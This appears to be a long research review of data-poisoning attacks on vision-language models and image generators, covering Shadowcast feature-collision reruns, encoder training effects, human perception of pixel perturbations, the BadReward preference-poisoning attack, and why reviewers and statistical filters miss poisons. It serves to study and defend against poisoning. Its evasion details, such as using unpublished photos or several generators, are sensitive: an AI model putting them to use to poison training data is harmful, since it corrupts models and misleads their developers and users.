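
LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 both date from 2023 and are very different from the models people use now. Later researchers have rerun Shadowcast, usually as a baseline for their own attacks, with very mixed results.

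The clearest failure of feature matching is in *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark from Fudan University, Singapore Management University and the University of Melbourne. The researchers tried to make LLaVA-1.5 and the newer Qwen2.5-VL call cars bananas. They altered 200 banana pictures to match the features of car pictures, with the usual pixel budget of 8, mixed them with 20,000 clean examples, and kept the encoder frozen. The success rate was 0.0% on both models.

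Their explanation is that Shadowcast was designed for swaps between similar things, such as two politicians or two warning lights. This may well be part of the reason. A banana picture has to move further in feature space than a fuel light does, so the match may have been poor. Even with a perfect match, the language model would need a larger change to write "banana" instead of "car".

But competition from clean data could explain the failure equally well. The clean examples came from widely used collections of everyday scenes, in which cars are common, so the 200 poisons had to outweigh many correctly described cars. The benchmark's design may have made this worse. For tests that swap one concept for another, the researchers kept extra clean examples of the original concept in the training set, so that the model would give the false answer only when it saw a trigger (a marker such as an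 odd word in the question). Shadowcast has no trigger and is supposed to change the answer for every car, so if its test included those extra examples, they worked against the attack.

The triggered attacks in the same benchmark fit this explanation. With a similar number of poisons, a single trigger word in the question made LLaVA-1.5 answer "banana" in 73.0% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL in 77.5%, so the models could learn the swap. A model can still call a car a car when the trigger is absent, so the clean examples do not contradict the poisons. But these attacks also used openly false answers, so the comparison does not show whether the trigger or the false answers mattered more.

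Guo and colleagues had much more success with Shadowcast. They poisoned 5% of the data to make four models, including Qwen2.5-VL, describe people as dogs. The attack succeeded in 56% to 58% of cases when the models captioned images and 63% to 66% when they answered questions. Older clean-label methods from image and video classification reached only 5% to 15%, while most attacks with openly false texts reached around 90%.

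These figures do not transfer directly to the original attack, because the test images carried a trigger pattern and the poisons had a looser limit. The results are also surprisingly similar across models. Guo and colleagues made the poisons with CLIP as the substitute encoder, so if the attack worked through a close feature match, LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder, should have been the easiest model to poison. But the success rates on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL were almost the same, so something else may have contributed, perhaps the reworded texts.

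Guo and colleagues class Shadowcast as a dirty-label attack because it rewrites the text paired with an image. Under their definition, a clean-label attacker may change only the image in an existing image-text pair. Shadowcast is clean-label in the sense used here because the new text is still true of the image. The distinction matters to an attacker who can replace images but not captions, such as the buyer of an expired web domain.

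The original Biden–Trump images have also had a rerun under preference training, where feature collision reached only 12.5%, according to *DPOison-VL*.

The reruns do not contradict Xu and colleagues' result under its original conditions, a small fine-tuning set and a swap between related concepts, but they give little reason to expect 95% success under other conditions.

### When the encoder learns too

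The equivalence argument fails if training can change the encoder. Let φ stand for the encoder's weights. The gradient for them has two factors:

∇ℓ with respect to φ = (how the features change with φ) × (how the loss changes with the features)

The second factor is nearly the same for the poison and the falsely captioned check-engine photograph because their features are nearly the same. The first factor depends on all the encoder's intermediate computations, which differ because the poison shows a fuel light with a faint pattern over it and the photograph shows an actual engine light. Training on the same text therefore changes the encoder differently for each image. After even one update, their features may no longer match, and nothing in the training makes them match again.

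Training also tends to push the poison's features in the direction that defeats the attack, as when the single poison frog got its frog features back. To see how this can happen in the toy case, suppose that engine features count against the answer "low fuel", with a weight of −1, and that the poison's engine feature of 0.95 comes entirely from the faint pattern. The poison's score is then 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90, while the training target is 1. Training can increase the score by raising the weight, which teaches the model the false association, or by making the encoder less sensitive to the pattern, which repairs the encoder without changing how it encodes real engine lights. If both parts learn at the same rate, training initially does equal amounts of each.

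The outcome therefore depends on whether the encoder removes the engine features from the poison before the weight rises above zero. Once the weight is positive, those features count in favour of "low fuel", and training no longer tends to remove them. An encoder that learns much more slowly than the language model may not remove them in time, and the attack would then work much as it does with a frozen encoder. A short fine-tuning run like the one with 28 updates might also leave the encoder's features almost unchanged. Unfreezing the encoder should weaken the attack, but by how much will depend on the training settings.

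No published test of Shadowcast with a trained encoder seems to settle this. Later comparisons have tended to keep the encoder frozen, as *BackdoorVLM* did in its main tests. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025), which also uses Shadowcast as a baseline, describes freezing the language model too and training only the adapter between them.

The nearest evidence comes from a different attack in *BackdoorVLM*. The researchers put a small, visible patch of noise on training and test images, again to make the model say "banana" for "car". They poisoned 5% of the data and varied which parts of the model they trained.

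| Parts trained | Method | Success rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Encoder only | Full | 41.4% |
| Language model only | Full | 64.0% |
| Language model and projector | Full | 64.8% |
| All parts | Full | 77.1% |
| Language model and projector | LoRA | 82.3% |
| All parts | LoRA | 21.1% |

Training the encoder as well raised the success rate from 64.8% to 77.1% with full fine-tuning, but cut it from 82.3% to 21.1% with LoRA. The LoRA model with the trained encoder also output "banana" for 12.8% of the test cases without a patch. The researchers note that a fair comparison would need separate settings for each training method, so the LoRA result may partly reflect a poorly tuned run.

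The increase under full fine-tuning probably does not carry over to feature collision. A patch appears in training and in use, so an encoder that learns to detect it better helps the attacker. But Shadowcast's faint pattern is present only in the poisons, so an encoder that learns to recognise it can distinguish the poisons from users' real photographs, which the attacker wants to avoid.

Unfreezing the encoder has drawbacks, even if it weakens the attack. In *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual practice of freezing the encoder, because an encoder without safety training stays exposed to harmful images. But they also report that fine-tuning a larger share of a model's weights does more damage to its existing safety training. A developer who unfreezes the encoder only to disrupt feature collision could therefore end up with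 a model that is harder to poison in this way but more likely to follow harmful requests.

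## Perception experiments: what people notice in slightly altered images

Researchers who call a feature-collision poison "imperceptible" may mean that people cannot tell it from the original photograph when they see both, or that they cannot spot it when they see it alone, as reviewers of training data normally do. They may also mean that people cannot tell what the alteration imitates, even if they notice it. For example, a person might notice that a photograph of a low-fuel light has been altered without realizing that the alteration imitates a check-engine light.

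The Nightshade and Shadowcast papers did not test their altered images with human viewers. BadReward, which describes an attack on preference training, includes an audit in which annotators viewed collision poisons. Most of the other evidence comes from images altered to make a classifier answer wrongly. These images are made in much the same way as collision poisons, so they should look broadly similar, though the exact detection rates may differ.

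### Spotting an altered photograph on its own

The most relevant survey is by Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. They showed 330 people 50 bird photographs each and asked whether each photograph had been altered. The set contained ten birds in five versions, one unaltered and four in which each pixel could change by at most 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps out of 255. Each version therefore received about 3,300 answers.

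People spotted over 80% of the images altered with a budget of 8 and more than half of those altered with a budget of 4. They did badly at smaller budgets and almost always missed the 1-step alterations.

Xu and colleagues gave Shadowcast a perturbation budget of 8. Before the survey began, Redgrave and Czajka showed participants an 8-step image as their example of a highly perturbed picture. They concluded that alterations of this size may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks.

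This seriously undermines the claim that a budget of 8 makes a poison invisible, but alterations were easier to spot in the survey than in real reviewing. Participants knew that many of the images were altered and had seen examples of what to look for. The set also included the clean version of every bird, so they could compare the two versions from memory.

A detection rate also means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of clean images that people wrongly call altered. Four in five of the images were altered, and someone who answered "altered" every time would have detected every altered one. Redgrave and Czajka plot the false-alarm rate but do not discuss it. It was presumably low, because people rarely flagged the 1-step versions, and anyone who often flagged clean birds would have flagged those about as often.

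*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke et al., 2025) used a design closer to a reviewer's situation. Each participant rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered ones on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". The images were drawn at random from a large pool, so few participants would have seen both versions of a picture. Across 346 participants, none of the six attacks tested produced images that passed as unmodified.

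Those attacks had no pixel budget. Three changed colours and three used diffusion models, so the result is not direct evidence about 8-step noise. It does suggest that attackers' own impressions are a poor guide to what people notice, since such attacks are meant to go unnoticed. Fazlija and colleagues also found that many earlier papers on these attacks had not evaluated image quality or had relied only on computed scores. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, consistently detected only four of the six attacks, so it was not a full substitute for human viewers.

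### With the original to compare

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured how strong a change has to be before people can tell an image from its original. Participants started with an unaltered picture of a panda, a macaw or a cat, then pressed a key to strengthen an alteration step by step until they could just see a difference. They could return to the original at any time. The analysis included 42 people and excluded 26 others who had failed attention checks.

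The table gives some median results for simple alterations, which lightened dark values and darkened light values by a fixed number of steps.

| Picture | What changed | Just-noticeable change, in steps |
|---|---|---:|
| Panda | Central square, 101 by 101 pixels | 6 |
| Panda | Whole picture | 9.5 |
| Cat | Central square, 101 by 101 pixels | 12 |
| Panda | All three colours of 96 scattered pixels | 31 |
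| Cat | Central rectangle, 8 by 12 pixels | 35 |
| Cat | Red value of 288 pixels around the eyes | 37 |
| Cat | Red value of 288 scattered pixels | 62 |

The largest of these numbers is ten times the smallest, so a pixel budget does not predict visibility. The last two rows change the same number of values in the same picture, but people noticed the change around the eyes much sooner, probably because they were looking there. On the panda, a change to only a square was easier to see than a change to the whole picture. Sen and colleagues suggest that the square's edges stood out against the black-and-white animal.

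People noticed noise designed to fool a network more easily than a change applied evenly to the whole picture. For the macaw image, the median size at which they noticed noise from projected gradient descent works out to about 2 steps per colour value (a root-mean-square average, so some values moved further). They did not notice the even change until it reached 8.5 steps. For the panda image, they noticed noise from a one-step attack when it averaged about 4 steps.

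So when participants could compare an image with the original, at least half of them could see such noise at sizes probably well within a budget of 8. However, these results come from only three pictures, and switching between two versions in the same place on a screen makes small differences unusually easy to see.

A limit on pixel changes also doesn't guarantee that people will still see the same object in a picture. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked 99 people to name the object in small CIFAR-10 pictures. They allowed each colour value to change by up to a tenth of its range, or 25.5 steps, the same limit that Zhu and colleagues used for the Convex Polytope poisons.

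People named 91% of the unaltered pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 79% for alterations that fooled a classifier while keeping the picture as similar as possible to the original, and to 36% for alterations that made it as dissimilar as possible. Both kinds of alteration had the same perturbation budget, so no one could have predicted the difference from the budget.

Sharif and colleagues argued that the limit permits visible attacks, but that whether a particular attack is visible depends on other things. They did not conclude that published attacks are generally visible. They also noted that a lower limit might make it impossible to fool people, though it might also stop some attacks on the classifier.

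Researchers seem to have adopted pixel limits largely out of habit. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used such limits. About half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and none of the rest offered evidence that the limits match what people see.

### Why fur hides what a clear sky shows

The eye responds mainly to contrast, the difference in brightness between neighbouring areas relative to how bright they are. If noise makes a mid-grey wall alternate between 8 steps lighter and 8 steps darker, the light and dark spots on a typical screen differ by about 14% of their combined brightness. Under good conditions, people can see patterns with a contrast of 1% or less, so 8 steps is not a small change on a plain surface.

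A pattern's visibility also depends on how fine it is. People are most sensitive to patterns with a few light-dark cycles per degree of their field of view, and less sensitive to finer ones. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) describes a laboratory set-up in which a picture 15 centimetres wide, viewed from 61 centimetres away, filled 14.2 degrees. A 336-pixel picture shown that way would have about 24 pixels per degree, so noise that alternated from one pixel to the next would have about 12 cycles per degree. This is finer than the eye's best range, but people can still see it if the contrast is high enough. Enlarging the picture makes the pattern coarser and usually easier to see.

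Texture makes noise harder to see because it already contains contrast at a similar scale. Neighbouring pixels in a dog's fur may differ by 40 steps, so adding or subtracting 8 leaves something that still looks like fur. In a clear sky, they may differ by only one or two steps, and the same noise supplies nearly all the visible detail. Viewers can find this odd without seeing the original because skies are not normally speckled.

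Whether people notice a change also depends on where they look. Elsayed and colleagues note that eyesight is sharp only in roughly the central five degrees of the visual field and declines steadily away from there, so someone who glances at a dashboard light in the middle of a photograph may not see fine noise near the edge. They also observe that a small change can look larger in dark parts of an image, so a photograph of a warning light on a black instrument panel may be a fairly poor place to hide noise.

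### What the similarity scores miss

If r is the root-mean-square change in steps, then

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / r)

For a budget of 8, the minimum is 20 × log₁₀(31.9), or 30.1 decibels. Halving the budget raises the minimum by about 6 decibels, to 36.1 for a budget of 4 and 42.1 for a budget of 2.

The macaw results show that PSNR alone is a poor guide to whether people can see a change. People could just see a difference when the PSNR was about 42 decibels for the gradient-descent noise and 29.5 for the even change. A picture with a PSNR of 35 could therefore look altered by the noise but untouched by the even change.

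PSNR also ignores where the changes are. Shifting every value in a 336×336-pixel picture by 8 steps gives the same score as shifting only a 34×34-pixel square by 80 steps. PSNR does not measure whether the subject stays the same, either. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an example with handwritten digits in which a different digit is closer to the original than a noisy copy is, according to squared error, the distance on which PSNR is based.

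SSIM partly accounts for texture because it compares patterns within small patches. For example, a patch of sky might have values that typically vary by 2 steps, and a patch of fur might have values that vary by 40. If independent noise with a typical size of 8 steps is added to both, the sky scores about 0.51 and the fur 0.98 with the usual constants, which matches what people would see. But the overall score is an average across patches, so a picture that is one-tenth sky and nine-tenths fur scores about 0.93, even though a viewer could notice the noise in the sky at once.

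SSIM can also rank the similarity of pictures in an order that few people would accept. In one example from Sharif and colleagues, pictures of two different animals score 0.89, while a noisy copy of one of them scores only 0.77 against its original. In another, swapping one actor's face for another's gives 0.95, while adding noise gives 0.87. Slightly moving or rotating a picture of a horse reduces its score to 0.36, though it still plainly shows the same horse.

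These experiments did not test LPIPS, which relies on a network's features. The nearest evidence comes from Sen and colleagues, who measured distances between the last hidden features of InceptionV3. When people could just see a change to the macaw, the median feature distance was more than seven times as large for gradient-descent noise (13.6) as for scattered red dots (1.8).

LPIPS may do better, since it combines several network layers and its designers fitted it to human judgements. Sen and colleagues found that, of the measures they tried, the cube root of the summed cubes of the pixel changes best matched people's judgements, though still rather loosely.

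### Whether people can tell what an alteration imitates

A reviewer who could see a faint check-engine light in a photograph of a fuel light would know that something was wrong. This might happen with a visible overlay, like the aeroplane in the 50-poison frog attack. It is less clear whether it could happen with small pixel changes, because some of the patterns that networks use might also mean something to people.

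Elsayed and colleagues tested this with 38 people, who saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns. They chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. In some trials, the picture contained noise that pushed networks towards the wrong answer. In others, it contained the same noise turned upside down, which has the same overall strength but almost no effect on networks.

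People made more mistakes when the noise was the right way up. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.66, so the difference was about two-thirds of the typical spread in people's error rates.

People could have made more mistakes only because the noise hid important parts of the picture. Elsayed and colleagues therefore added trials in which neither answer was right. For example, they altered a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog" and had people answer "cat" or "dog". People chose the answer the picture had been altered towards more than half the time, which hidden detail alone would not explain.

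The noise reached 32 steps in the main trials and 40 in those with no right answer, and the researchers chose it to be noticeable, so the experiment is not evidence about invisible changes. The effect was also much less striking when Veerabadran and colleagues let people look at the cats and dogs for as long as they wanted. The error rate was then 13.5% with the noise the right way up and 8.9% with it flipped. They accepted that the noise might have caused part of the original effect by hiding detail.

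The main experiments limited alterations to 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps and gave participants no time limit. In one version, participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette. One copy had been altered to look more like a cat to a group of networks, and the other more like a truck. People chose the first slightly more often than chance when asked which looked more like a cat, and leaned towards the second when asked which looked more like a truck. A general preference for the clearer or less noisy copy could not have produced both results.

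With a budget of 2 steps, people agreed with the networks on 52% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. A network not used to make the alterations agreed on 85.3%. Averaged over all four budgets, people chose the predicted image 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The 2-step result is statistically reliable because 389 people took part, but the effect was small, with a Cohen's d of 0.18, less than a fifth of the typical spread between participants. Google DeepMind (2024), where some of the researchers worked, reported that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

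These results qualify the idea that people do not use non-robust features at all, because some of the patterns seem to mean a little to people, though much less than to networks. Veerabadran and colleagues also found that people saw more of the intended object in alterations made with transformers, the kind of network used for the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5, than in those made with an older design. The transformers' alterations tended to follow the picture's edges.

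These results don't show that a reviewer could identify a poison's target by looking at it, because the participants knew which object to look for and chose between two pictures. When people classified single altered images, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps, so the omelette still looked like an omelette. The researchers also used six networks at once to make the alterations and designed them to survive rotation and resizing, which favours patterns that many networks share. A collision aimed at a single encoder may rely more on that encoder's quirks, which would mean even less to a person.

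Researchers disagree about how much people can understand of such images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people can often guess a machine's wrong answer. But their images included synthetic patterns and plainly visible changes, such as a small patch of altered pixels near the border of a photograph. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and machines was weak, and attributed much of it to educated guesses based on colour and the small number of possible answers. When they controlled for such clues, agreement fell to near chance. Small collision perturbations contain fewer clues than these images, so a reviewer is far more likely to see unexplained noise than a second subject.

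### Fifty poisons among 3,550 images

The training set in the strongest Shadowcast test contained 3,500 clean images and 50 poisons. Suppose one person checks all of them for signs of alteration. If h is the share of poisons the reviewer flags (the hit rate) and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged images that are poisons is

50h / (50h + 3,500f)

Nobody has measured h and f for Shadowcast's poisons, so the rates in this table are assumptions. The 80% hit rate comes from the bird survey at 8 steps.

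| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Poisons flagged | Clean images flagged | Poisons among flagged images | Poisons missed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 1% | 40 | 35 | 53% | 10 |
| 80% | 10% | 40 | 350 | 10% | 10 |
| 50% | 10% | 25 | 350 | 7% | 25 |
| 20% | 10% | 10 | 350 | 3% | 40 |
| 4% | 4% | 2 | 140 | 1.4% | 48 |

In the second row, the reviewer catches most of the poisons, but nine of every ten flagged images are clean because clean images outnumber poisons by 70 to one. A developer who deleted everything flagged would lose a tenth of the clean data and keep 10 poisons. That may be worthwhile, since Shadowcast needed about 30 poisons to succeed more than 60% of the time on the warning-light task. With a 20% hit rate, 40 poisons would remain and the attack would still be strong. The last row describes a reviewer who cannot tell poisons from clean images, so the flagged pile contains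 the same 1.4% of poisons as the full set.

The low share of poisons among the flagged images is less of a problem if the reviewer sorts the images by subject. The false alarms would be spread over kitchens, dogs and street scenes, while the 40 flagged poisons would all show low-fuel lights. That many grainy fuel lights in a general dataset would look suspicious even to someone who knew nothing about feature collision.

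A developer who only wants to know whether an attack happened can check a sample. A random tenth of the set would contain about 5 poisons. The chance of flagging at least one is about 98% with an 80% hit rate and about 64% with a 20% hit rate. The reviewer would then have to tell the flagged poisons from about 35 false alarms, and sorting by subject would help less with so few poisons.

Real reviewers would probably do worse than 80%. In the bird survey, 80% of the images were altered, compared with 1.4% here, and people generally miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. Time is another constraint. The *SCOOTER* protocol allows about 18 minutes for 106 images and some preliminary checks, or 10 seconds per image. At that speed, 3,550 images would take ten hours of steady concentration. Spending two seconds on each would cut this to two hours but leave little time to look beyond the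 main subject.

Many people would also review the images as thumbnails. If software shrinks a 336-pixel image to 112 pixels, each new pixel averages nine old ones. Independent changes of 8 steps up or down would mostly cancel, leaving a typical change of about 2.7 steps. The changes in a real poison are not fully independent, so somewhat more would survive. Even so, the thumbnail could look clean while the full-size file in the training set kept its altered features. Viewing images at full size or larger avoids this, but fewer fit on the screen.

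A reviewer normally has no original for comparison, so much of the sensitivity people showed with the panda and the macaw doesn't help. Noise on a plain background can still reveal a poison, but a busy picture may show nothing obviously wrong. Xu and colleagues took their base images from an ordinary web search, so a reviewer with a suspicious image might be able to find the unaltered version the same way. An attacker could prevent this by using unpublished photographs.

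The instructions given to reviewers may matter most. Reviewers of training data often have to judge only whether the caption fits, and noise usually becomes visible well before it stops people from recognizing what a picture shows. A reviewer could notice grain in an image of a low-fuel light, attribute it to a cheap camera or heavy compression, and correctly answer that the caption is accurate.

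## BadReward: feature collision put before human annotators

The last stage of training for many image generators is preference training. Annotators pick the better of two pictures made for the same prompt, and the developer trains the generator to make more pictures like the ones they picked. Duan and colleagues designed BadReward to attack this stage. One of the two pictures is a feature-collision poison, and an honest annotator labels the pair.

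An attacker might want a generator to put glasses on anyone described as old. The attacker submits pairs of pictures for prompts such as "a portrait of an old man". One is a good portrait of a man without glasses, altered so that its features nearly match those of a man with glasses. The other is a visibly worse portrait, also without glasses. The annotator picks the good one, but a model that receives both pictures through the attacked encoder learns that people prefer old men with glasses.

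Preference training is fairly new in image generation. Duan and colleagues surveyed 14 generators released since mid-2023 and found that none had reported using it before May 2025. All five generators with public technical reports since August 2025 had used it.

### How a choice becomes a reward

One common method is to train a reward model, which gives a score r(p, x) for how good picture x is as a response to prompt p. If x₁ is the picture the annotator chose and x₂ the one they rejected, training minimises

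−log σ(r(p, x₁) − r(p, x₂))

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If the chosen picture currently scores 1 point less than the rejected one, σ gives 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the scores apart strongly. Once the chosen picture scores 2 points more, the loss is 0.13 and there is little left to learn.

In the 2025 version of the paper, the reward model was a small network on top of a frozen CLIP encoder. The pixels affect the score only through CLIP's features, so the equivalence argument for Shadowcast applies too. If the altered portrait had exactly the features of a man with glasses, the pair would train the reward model just as if the annotator had preferred a picture of a man with glasses. The attacker also ensures that the rejected picture lacks the target concept, which gives the reward model a clear difference to learn from.

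The generator then learns from the reward model through a method called Flow-GRPO. It generates a small group of pictures for each prompt, and training makes the pictures with above-average scores more likely. If one picture in a group of four shows an old man with glasses, it tends to score highest, so more of the later pictures have glasses. Training can amplify a small bias in the reward model this way, even though the generator never trains on a poisoned picture.

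Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the generator to make the chosen picture more probable relative to the rejected one, so the attacker has to match features in the generator's own image encoder, much as in Nightshade.

With either method, the attacker needs a copy of the right encoder and a way to submit pictures for annotation. Duan and colleagues say that they assume this access and cannot verify that attackers have it. Annotation platforms test their workers with questions that have known answers, but these tests do not help here because the annotators are doing their job properly.

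### What the poisoned generators drew

The revised 2026 version of the paper tests the attack on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Duan and colleagues poisoned 2% of the preference pairs, with a pixel budget of 8. Of the budgets they tried, 8 manipulated the reward model most strongly. The feature match had levelled off at that point, so a larger budget would have made the changes more visible for little gain.

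The poisons could even reverse a reward model's existing preference. Clean models usually scored accident pictures with blood below those without it, but poisoned models scored the pictures with blood higher more than 80% of the time.

The table gives the percentage of test pictures that contained the target concept, according to a majority of three AI judges.

| Word in prompt → target concept | SDXL, clean | SDXL, DPO | SDXL, GRPO | SD 3.5, clean | SD 3.5, DPO | SD 3.5, GRPO |
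|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accident → blood | 3.1 | 51.6 | 60.9 | 4.7 | 40.6 | 92.6 |
| Attractive → black skin | 2.3 | 87.5 | 52.4 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 67.6 |
| CEO → bald | 4.8 | 53.9 | 62.5 | 9.4 | 92.2 | 64.8 |
| Fruit → strawberry | 9.4 | 78.9 | 85.9 | 6.3 | 96.9 | 89.8 |
| Cat → anime style | 3.9 | 82.8 | 53.1 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 2.0 |
| Old → glasses | 26.6 | 96.9 | 84.4 | 7.8 | 92.2 | 87.5 |

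The highest rate was 96.88%, reached both for glasses on SDXL and for strawberries on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The strawberry result is more impressive because the clean model drew strawberries only 6.25% of the time, whereas clean SDXL already drew glasses on more than a quarter of old people.

Duan and colleagues also compared BadReward with two attacks on the earlier fine-tuning stage, Nightshade and a stronger one called B². They report that BadReward beat both in 7 of 12 combinations of model and goal, and tied in one. But this count uses the better of BadReward's results under two preference methods, DPO and GRPO, and an attacker cannot choose which method the developer uses. With DPO and GRPO counted separately, BadReward beat B² in only 8 of 24 cases.

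Ordinary quality tests would not reveal the attack. On general prompts, it changed standard scores for prompt fit and visual appeal by at most 0.6%. Safety filters helped only with blood. The Q16 filter stopped 149 of 159 bloody pictures, but only by rejecting three-quarters of all the accident pictures. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker stopped eight. Neither had much effect on the other five goals, because pictures such as a bald CEO contain nothing unsafe.

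### Why the anime cats failed

The attack did not make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw cats in a flat anime style. Duan and colleagues suggest that the model could hardly draw such cats even before the attack. In their examples, its cats stayed realistic even when the prompt asked for flat anime art, so the poisoned reward model had no cats in that style to reward.

This would matter for GRPO because a generator that draws the target concept with probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)⁴ chance of drawing it at least once in a group of four. That chance is 71% for glasses on clean SDXL. It is only 6% for black skin on clean Stable Diffusion 3.5, but over many groups that was enough for the attack to work. The clean model drew no anime cats in 256 attempts.

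A weak reward signal is a less likely explanation. The poisoned reward models favoured anime cats less strongly than most of the other concepts, but this was also true of glasses, and the glasses attack worked well. Still, zero in 256 is consistent with a true rate of about 1%, not far below the 1.6% starting rate at which the black-skin attack succeeded.

The explanation is also less convincing for DPO, which does not require the model to draw an anime cat first. Nightshade made the same model draw anime cats 52% of the time, so the model could learn the style from poisoned pictures. DPO may have limited this learning by discouraging large departures from the original model. Nobody has tested this, for example by teaching the model to draw anime cats and then repeating the attack.

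### What three annotators chose and flagged

Duan and colleagues ran a blind study with two conditions of 120 pairs each, 20 for each attack goal. In one condition, the better picture was a collision poison. In the other, it was an image that openly showed the target concept, such as an old man wearing glasses. Three annotators independently judged every pair, choosing the better picture in one task and flagging anomalies in another.

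| Result | Collision poison | Openly shows target concept |
|---|---:|---:|
| Preferred to the worse picture | 91.67% | 70.83% |
| Range for single annotators | 78.33–89.17% | 49.17–70.00% |
| Flagged as anomalous | 0.83% | 0.00% |
| Range for single annotators | 0.83–7.50% | 0.00–5.00% |

The overall preference rates are higher than any single annotator's, so they cannot be averages. They are presumably majority votes, in which case two of the three annotators had to agree.

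The preference result is good evidence for the central premise of the attack, because choosing the better picture is what real annotators do. The study's annotators gave 110 of the 120 collision pairs the label the attacker wanted. A developer who used only one annotator per pair would have got the opposite label on 11% to 22% of the pairs, depending on the annotator, and those pairs would have trained the reward model to avoid the target concept. Even with the least favourable annotator, the intended labels outnumbered the opposite ones by more than three to one. In the training experiments, every poison appears to have had the intended label, so the reported success rates may be slightly too high.

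The audit is much weaker evidence that people cannot see the alterations. The 0.83% rate represents one pair out of 120, and with so few pairs the true rate could be as high as about 4.5%. The majority vote also excludes pairs that only a minority of annotators flagged, and one annotator flagged nine of the collision pairs. Given the published ranges, between 9 and 18 of the 120 pairs (7.5% to 15%) must have been flagged by at least one annotator. A developer who rechecked every flagged pair would therefore look at many more poisons than the 0.83% rate suggests.

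It is also unclear whether the annotators would have flagged anything. No picture that openly showed the target concept got a majority of flags, but most of those pictures gave no reason for one, since a strawberry is a good response to a prompt for fruit. The lack of flags is therefore only weak evidence that the audit was insensitive. The audit needed some pictures with an obvious fault, such as heavy noise, to show that the annotators would catch one. Without them, a low flag rate could mean either that the alterations were hard to see or that the annotators weren't looking for them.

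The study also did not report a false-alarm rate for ordinary pairs. The closest substitute is the flag rate for pictures that openly showed the target concept, since their pixels were not altered. Individual annotators flagged up to 5% of those pictures and up to 7.5% of the poisons, a difference too small to show that anyone noticed the noise.

The main paper leaves the full protocol to a supplement and does not give the viewing size, the time allowed or the wording of the audit question, which would help to interpret these results. The annotators got an oral briefing on the task and a warning about disturbing content. If they were asked about anything strange in the picture, they might not have thought slight grain worth reporting, especially in AI-generated pictures. In the bird survey, people who knew they were looking for alterations spotted over 80% of 8-step images.

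The similarity scores suggest the changes were not especially subtle. A PSNR of 35.4 to 36.0 decibels means a typical change of about 4 steps per colour value. LPIPS was 0.22 to 0.23, three times the limit that Shan and colleagues set for Nightshade.

Even so, the study is a clear improvement on the 2025 version, which called the alterations imperceptible without asking any viewers. That version's PSNR values were 24.4 to 27.8 decibels, too low for any image altered within an 8-step budget. Duan and colleagues describe the new study as small and its evidence as "direct but limited".

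### What statistical filters caught

Duan and colleagues also tested six automatic detectors, setting each threshold on clean pairs to give a target false-alarm rate. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an example is from the average, adjusted for how much the clean data varies. An isolation forest measures how easily random cuts separate an example from the rest. The other two detectors flagged chosen pictures that a clean reward model scored unusually low, either alone or relative to the rejected picture.

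| Detector | Poisons caught at 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mahalanobis, features of chosen picture | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Mahalanobis, difference between the two pictures | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Isolation forest, features of chosen picture | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Isolation forest, difference between the two pictures | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| Low reward for chosen picture | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Low reward relative to rejected picture | 1.1% | 4.5% |

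In a set of 10,000 pairs with 200 poisons, the best detector would catch about 48 poisons at a 5% false-positive rate and discard 490 clean pairs. The other 152 poisons would probably be enough for an attack. In the 2025 experiments, poisoning 1% of the data sometimes worked better than poisoning 2% or 3%.

Even the 23.8% may make the detector look better than it is. The poisons all came from one generator, Flux.1, while the clean pictures came from 18, so Duan and colleagues warn that the detector may have partly recognised the source of the pictures. An attacker who used several generators might be harder to catch.

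These results are consistent with a 2025 survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, which says that clean-label poisons lie too close to legitimate data for simple label checks and standard statistical filters to catch. The survey recommends auditing the features instead, but Mahalanobis distance, a basic audit of this kind, still missed three-quarters of the poisons.

### Checking the picture against the text

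A more specific check is to look for the mismatch that a collision creates between picture and text in the attacked encoder.

The reward detectors come close to doing this, because a clean reward model should give a low score to a picture whose features include something the prompt did not ask for. The poisons tended to score lower, and a randomly chosen poison looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean pair about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for guessing. But the difference was too small to be useful, probably because glasses do not contradict a prompt about an old man.

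Existing filters did very badly on Shadowcast in Li and colleagues' tests of TraceGuard, although it should be easier to catch because a check-engine light does contradict a text about low fuel. A filter that discards the pairs with the lowest CLIP agreement removed 5.18% of the clean examples and none of the poisons. Another filter, VDC, uses a multimodal language model to look for inconsistencies between picture and text. It removed 14% of the poisons and 23.41% of the clean examples, so deleting examples at random would have worked better.

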